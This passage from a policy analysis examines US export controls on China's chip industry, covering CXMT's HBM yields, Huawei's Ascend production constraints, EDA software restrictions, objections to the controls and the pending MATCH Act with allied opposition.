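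Its yields are much further behind. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said as little as 20% of the output was usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Popa also expects production to start within two months of late October. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to start production to China's memory shortage and the restrictions on equipment. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

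At a 25% yield, each working stack costs nearly three times as much as at a 70% yield, but Chinese chip designers have no legal foreign supplier and may pay the higher price. The yield gap could also close quickly. In the eight-layer example, raising the success rate per layer from 84% to 96% would bring CXMT's yield up to SK Hynix's.

No public figure shows whether memory or processors now limit Huawei's output, but the two can be roughly compared. Before the memory control took effect, Huawei and other Chinese firms reportedly bought 13 million stacks from Samsung. An Ascend 910C uses eight, and Grunewald and Akula assume that 70% of packaged chips work, so each working chip takes about 11.4 stacks. At that rate, the stockpile was enough for 1.14 million chips. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 in 2025, which would have left enough memory for about 340,000 more.

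Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese firms would add 7 million units of high-bandwidth memory, mostly HBM3, in 2026, enough for about 600,000 chips. They call the estimate highly uncertain. They write "dies", but their arithmetic works only if the units are complete stacks.

Ten immersion machines could supply enough processor silicon for about a million 910Cs a year at a 20% yield, or 730,000 after the same packaging losses. Memory would then limit production more than processors if Chinese firms made fewer than about 4.5 million stacks this year. That seems likely because CXMT's HBM3E has had a late and poor start, although its HBM3 output is unknown. Some Ascend chips may use fewer stacks, which would have made the stockpile last longer, but other companies own part of it.

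Better processor yields would worsen the memory shortage. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's lithography machines to be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, more than the known memory supply could support. Huawei has announced its own HBM, which CXMT or Huawei's partners may manufacture, so Huawei's output will increasingly depend on Chinese memory yields.

### What design software does

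Engineers describe what a chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a circuit, places the components, routes the wires between them and simulates the result. The process has more than 40 steps, and few companies make tools for all of them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, an October 2025 CSIS paper by Reinsch and Junusova, puts the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at about 75% of the world market. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), of SemiAnalysis, put it above 85%, partly because they count Ansys, which Synopsys has bought.

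The software also has to match the fab. Each fab issues process design kits, which are libraries of the components it can manufacture, and EDA firms build these kits into their tools. This close cooperation makes it hard for newcomers to enter the market. Mistakes are also expensive. TrendForce cites a Siemens figure that only 14% of new chip designs now succeed at the first attempt, down from 24% two years earlier.

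### Two ways to restrict it, and the reversal of 2025

The US government can refuse licences for the software. In August 2022 it and its allies did so for tools that design gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers need for the most advanced nodes. The American vendors removed that feature and kept selling the rest. In December 2024 BIS clarified that the keys that unlock software need the same licences as the software itself. A company on the Entity List therefore needs permission even to renew access to a program it already has.

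The other method is to restrict the fabs. The foreign direct product rule bars any fab, anywhere, from making advanced AI chips for a Chinese designer who used American EDA tools, even if the designer bought the tools before the ban or pirated them. Enforcement has been uneven. TSMC made AI chips for Huawei's shell companies until Washington ordered a halt in November 2024. The rule also cannot stop Huawei from using SMIC.

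In late May 2025 BIS went much further and sent letters to the three big vendors. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), the letter to Cadence required a licence for two broad categories of EDA software whenever a party to the transaction was in China. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes this as a response to China's halt of rare earth exports. Washington withdrew the requirement in early July as part of the rare earths deal, and Synopsys and Cadence announced that they were restoring access, as Kharon, a research firm, reported. Chinese customers were cut off for about six weeks, which was too short to show how well they could manage without the software.

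### How far China can do without it

Chinese EDA tools can already replace foreign ones in parts of the design process. Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, claims that its tools support designs down to 7 nm, while Huawei claims that its tools support 14 nm and above. A 2023 Chinese industry report found that domestic tools covered about 70% of EDA categories but did not yet form a complete set. Reinsch and Junusova report that Empyrean compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to "coming to carmakers and asking to build rockets".

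Chinese EDA firms spend about $270 million a year on research, out of $4.6 billion spent worldwide. Empyrean spent 73% of its revenue on research in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce, and its profits shrank sharply.

Huawei has shown that a determined company can keep designing chips with old software. It bought ten-year licences for tools that support designs down to 7 nm, and sanctions then cut it off from updates and technical support. It still designed the phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. SMIC can provide the design kits for its own processes, so Huawei needs American vendors mainly to build those kits into their tools and find errors. Without that help, Huawei's engineers have to do this work themselves or with Chinese tools, and each new process adds more of it.

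Kleinhans (2022), in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma*, thought it highly likely that Chinese alternatives would appear for parts of the design process or certain types of chip, because China's fabs and chip designers were becoming more competitive. He expected this even though EDA looks like a perfect chokepoint, since it is indispensable, very few firms make it, and newcomers face high barriers. Reinsch and Junusova agree about what China can replace but put more of the blame on US policy, arguing that the controls push Chinese customers towards domestic tools and so speed up the loss of American leadership.

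Their market figures do not prove this. The figures show Chinese firms' share of the home market rising from 6% in 2018 to 11.5% in 2020, and then only to 12.5% in 2022. Most of that growth came before the August 2022 control, although the sanctions on Huawei had begun in 2019. The paper also reports that the big three's share fell from 90% in 2021 to about 80% in 2023, which would fit the argument better. But the two series must measure different things, because the big three could not have held 90% in 2021 if Chinese firms had kept their 11.5% share from 2020.

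The paper's summary ranks worker shortages and weak enforcement as bigger threats in chip design than substitution. The paper's funders include the equipment maker Applied Materials and an EDA industry group, which have an interest in looser controls. Still, the 2025 cut-off gave every Chinese customer a reason to test domestic tools, and that reason remained after access was restored.

### Which lever lasts longer

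The American lead in design software will probably outlast the foreign lead in HBM. Reinsch and Junusova cite experts who expect China to need at least another decade to develop leading EDA tools, whereas CXMT could be mass-producing HBM3E next year. But Huawei needs new memory stacks for every AI chip it sells, while it can use the same design program for years.

How long the memory control remains effective depends on the equipment controls. One analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite found that CXMT probably has enough machines to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to expand or move to newer generations. Those generations will probably need hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that makes stacks thinner, and the December 2024 rule did not restrict hybrid bonding machines. If CXMT can keep buying equipment, the ban on foreign HBM may lose most of its effect within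 a few years.

A full ban on electronic design automation (EDA) software would hurt Chinese designers most when they need the newest tools to have chips made by TSMC or Samsung. But limits on foreign fabs already stop them from having advanced AI chips made there.

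## Objections: Chinese self-sufficiency, lost sales and allied consent

Chinese firms are already replacing foreign memory and parts of the design software, and critics say the controls speed this up. William Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS made that argument about chipmaking equipment in November 2024, and Reinsch and Junusova made it about design software a year later.

### Self-sufficiency

Export controls could plausibly help Chinese toolmakers improve. A toolmaker improves its machines largely by having a fab run them and report what goes wrong. Chinese fabs had little reason to do this for local toolmakers while they could buy better machines abroad. Once Washington might cut off those imports at any time, a worse Chinese machine could be the safer purchase.

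In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, and the company formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US export control applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future ones because Washington had blocked sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018.

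The YMTC example comes from Gregory Allen, a defender of the controls, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He accepts that the controls made Chinese officials and companies want domestic equipment more, but he doesn't think they necessarily got it sooner.

Allen points out that China set its targets before the controls. A government roadmap of September 2015 called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes before 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm before 2025. It also called for a Chinese immersion DUV machine before 2025 and a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. The state was already funding this effort through its main chip fund, which invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Allen also cites $1.3 billion in state support for Naura, another toolmaker, but that money came in 2021, three years after the ZTE ban, so it is weak evidence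 of what China would have spent without controls.

Allen also compares semiconductors with solar cells and electric cars. Washington never restricted the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. Washington didn't restrict electric cars either. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys more than 95% of its parts locally, according to a Chinese state newspaper, and its suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese rivals. In semiconductors, the research firm Bernstein expected China to beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for equipment and materials.

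These cases show that China can displace foreign suppliers without any push from export controls, but not that controls slow China down. Chipmaking equipment is far more complex than solar equipment, as Allen himself stresses, and that alone could explain why China has made less progress with it.

Market shares also suggest that five years of controls had not produced a self-sufficient Chinese industry. Allen found that Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value in 2023, and 9.6% of what fabs in China bought. Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15%. They sold almost entirely to fabs making older chips. But these figures also weaken Allen's point about the 2015 targets, because eight years of targets had not produced self-sufficiency either. Beijing can set a target, but fab managers choose the machines, and the controls gave them a new reason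 to choose Chinese ones.

Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast from 2015, then somewhat more slowly after 2021. If controls had set off the boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggests that the early controls increased China's motivation without cutting off foreign help, and that the 2022 and 2023 rules then cut off much of that help. Until October 2022, American firms could generally sell parts and advice to Chinese toolmakers. Allen also suggests that Chinese fabs may have been stockpiling so many foreign machines that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. He says the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. The data also exclude the companies that matter most for lithography, which are Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and the state-run Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE).

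SMEE said in 2023 that it would begin delivering a machine for 28 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (2026) found no confirmation that any fab uses SMEE's scanner in production. China therefore appears to have missed its 2025 goal for immersion DUV, at least at commercial scale.

EUV is further off, though China has made more progress than many people expected. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produces EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A commercial machine must also print accurately all day, for months, at a cost a fab can afford.

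The objection that export controls push China to make its own equipment is much stronger for some machines than for others. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, though Chinese firms would struggle to make enough of them quickly. A ban on foreign etching tools would send customers to Chinese firms that can already serve them. Banning immersion DUV machines would also create demand for a Chinese scanner, but a fab that needed one next year would have nowhere to buy it.

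### Lost sales and moved factories

Equipment makers fund research from sales, and China is the largest market for many of them. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that if American firms lose that market, they will have less to invest in the next generation of machines, and the controls could weaken the companies that give Washington its leverage. It also calls the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China's chip industry "a hypothesis—nothing more".

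Equipment makers' sales to China have grown so far. According to Allen, the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. ASML and the big Japanese suppliers did too. Sales could grow because the controls left most machines for older chips on sale and because Chinese fabs were buying ahead of future restrictions. Neither condition would hold under a country-wide ban, so this growth is weak evidence that such a ban would be harmless.

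ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave a better reason not to worry about lost sales in July 2024. He told investors that the company plans around world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. If China cannot buy machines for advanced chips, TSMC, Samsung or Intel will buy more of them to make the same chips. This reasoning works well for AI chips, which customers around the world want, but less well for older chips, because Chinese fabs build capacity partly with subsidies and for political reasons. Foreign chipmakers already fear a glut and would have little reason to replace all those orders.

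The controls have already changed where American companies build their machines. Allen divided the three firms' equipment sales to China by US exports of such equipment to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, so nearly everything the firms sold there came from American factories. It rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, so by then at most about a third of what they sold there still shipped from the United States. In 2020, KLA's chief executive explained the incentive to build abroad when he told investors that a new rule would affect machines made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

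Allen thinks the controls likely caused this shift, and the timing supports him, although companies also move production abroad to cut costs. So far, the United States has mainly lost factory jobs. The firms still own the technology, and the foreign direct product rule lets Washington control machines they build abroad. But industry sources told Allen that some Chinese customers have also adapted to this rule, by requiring both American and foreign suppliers to remove US citizens from the supply chains that serve them.

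### Stockpiling

Announcing a rule before it takes effect gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. *Balancing the Ledger* describes Chinese chipmakers rushing to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those countries' controls fully applied. The United States made this worse by updating its rules roughly once a year from 2022 to 2024, so buyers came to expect the next round.

By July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, were telling investors that Chinese fabs had bought more than they could "digest", which suggests that many machines had not yet been installed. A Lam Research executive described similar "inventory stocking" the next month. The jump in ASML's immersion sales to China that year is also consistent with stockpiling.

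This objection is hard to answer for exports of complete machines. A sales ban cannot affect machines already in Chinese warehouses, and many sections of the new rules came too late to stop those shipments. Supporters reply that stockpiled machines still need spare parts and expert maintenance, which is one reason they want to restrict servicing as well. They need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan to do that.

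### What the allies agreed to in 2023

The Dutch had withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, but the US equipment rules of October 2022 went much further and initially applied mainly to American suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to tighten their own controls. Japan's new rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules that September.

The allied rules were narrower than the American ones. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment but did not name China as a country of concern. The Dutch rules covered a few products and did not name China either. Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List for these purposes, and CSIS notes that allied governments, unlike Washington, did not apply their controls to goods made abroad. Allied companies could therefore keep supplying and servicing many Chinese fabs that American companies had to leave.

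The United States got its allies to cooperate on the most important machines, but the allies never agreed to stop helping particular Chinese companies. American toolmakers have complained about this ever since.

### The MATCH Act

Members of the House of Representatives introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and senators followed on 13 April. In both versions, American officials would identify the equipment and fabs to restrict, then ask allied governments to adopt matching controls within 150 days. If an ally did not, the United States would impose the controls itself.

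As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers machines and components that China cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate bill defines "comparable" by asking whether advanced chipmakers outside China would be equally willing to use the Chinese machine. This test would reduce the risk of handing customers to Chinese firms that can already supply them. But the House bill also covers some machines regardless of this test, including all immersion DUV scanners and the etching and deposition tools for through-silicon vias. The objection that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency applies most strongly to the etching and deposition tools.

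The bill would also restrict sales to all advanced Chinese fabs, and to any facility belonging to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. That would end CXMT's long exemption. The bill would still allow sales to existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a way to threaten allied toolmakers. The bill would let Washington claim authority over a foreign machine that has any controlled American content, or that contains a chip probably designed or made with American technology. Washington could also cut off the American components that allied toolmakers need. ChinaTalk notes that a firm that defied the rule could face fines or lose access to American technology.

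The House and Senate texts later diverged, mainly over servicing. Both original bills directed officials to deny licences for servicing equipment in the restricted fabs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the bill on 22 April. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the revised House version still required licences for servicing but no longer directed officials to deny them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Baumgartner offered in June, kept this softer wording and gave the allies more time. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced, puts more weight on "positive incentives" for allies but would still direct officials to deny the licences.

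The last column of the table shows how many immersion machines China could buy before the latest possible deadline if it kept up its 2024 pace of 90 a year.

| Text | Time for allies | Possible extension | Servicing licences for restricted fabs | Machines China could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, April | 150 days | 90 days | Denied | 59 |
| Senate bill, April | 150 days | 90 days | Denied | 59 |
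| House amendment, June | 240 days | 60 days | Required, but not denied by rule | 74 |

SMIC and its peers would need roughly 92 immersion machines to reach China's target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and the June timetable could let them buy most of these before the ban began. The Dutch government could refuse the licences in the meantime, and ASML might not be able to deliver that many machines in time. All three texts require officials who ask for an extension to explain how they are preventing stockpiling, but none freezes sales during the talks.

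As of 4 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law, but it was close to being added to the annual defence bill for 2027. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) listed it among three export-control bills that senators planned to attach. On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the chip measures. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), MATCH is one of the three bills and Scott's was the last approval needed. Of the other two, one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require companies to track advanced chips abroad. Congress still had to publish and pass the final package.

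Faisal reports that the negotiated version keeps the 150-day deadline and requires companies such as ASML to get American permission for servicing, with no outright ban. The effect would depend on how the Commerce Department handled the applications. An administration could refuse them all to put pressure on SMIC, or approve them if it wanted a trade deal with Beijing.

### Objections from Europe and the risk of retaliation

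The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, arguing that a sovereign country must decide its own export controls. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, warned that the bill would disproportionately affect European firms.

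Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls had no leakage. That may be true in the narrow sense that exporters obey European law. But that law still allows sales that Washington considers harmful, and Chinese buyers have reportedly moved machines bought for older chips to more advanced production lines.

A Dutch member of parliament called the bill "disastrous" for ASML. Faisal reports that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The bill would not stop all of those sales, and some demand would move to fabs elsewhere, so a direct loss of 20% of revenue is close to the worst case. That would still be a large loss for a company to suffer because of another country's law.

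Allied governments defied Washington in a similar dispute in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the allies have less reason to resist now, because they have negotiated over chip controls for years and already tolerate some use of the foreign direct product rule. The pipeline also served their energy needs, whereas the MATCH Act would mostly hurt a few companies.

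If the United States carried out its threat to cut ASML off from American parts, it would damage its own supply of AI chips, because TSMC uses ASML's EUV machines to produce advanced chips for American companies. The Dutch government knows this, so a credible deal probably needs some of the incentives in the Senate text as well as the threat.

China also objected in July, when senators moved to attach the three bills to the defence package (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China can retaliate in several ways. In 2023 it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron, and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Intel also gave up its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower that year after Chinese regulators withheld approval.

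ChinaTalk suggests that a law might provoke less retaliation than an order from the president, because American negotiators could tell Beijing that they had no power to lift it. It cites a 1974 trade law that restricted commerce with the Soviet Union and provoked little reaction because it came from Congress. A more recent precedent, the 2025 dispute over rare earths, ended with Washington giving up its new controls on design software. A statute would be harder to trade away than those controls were, but under the softer servicing rule the administration could still offer to approve licences, and Chinese officials would have good reason to ask for them.
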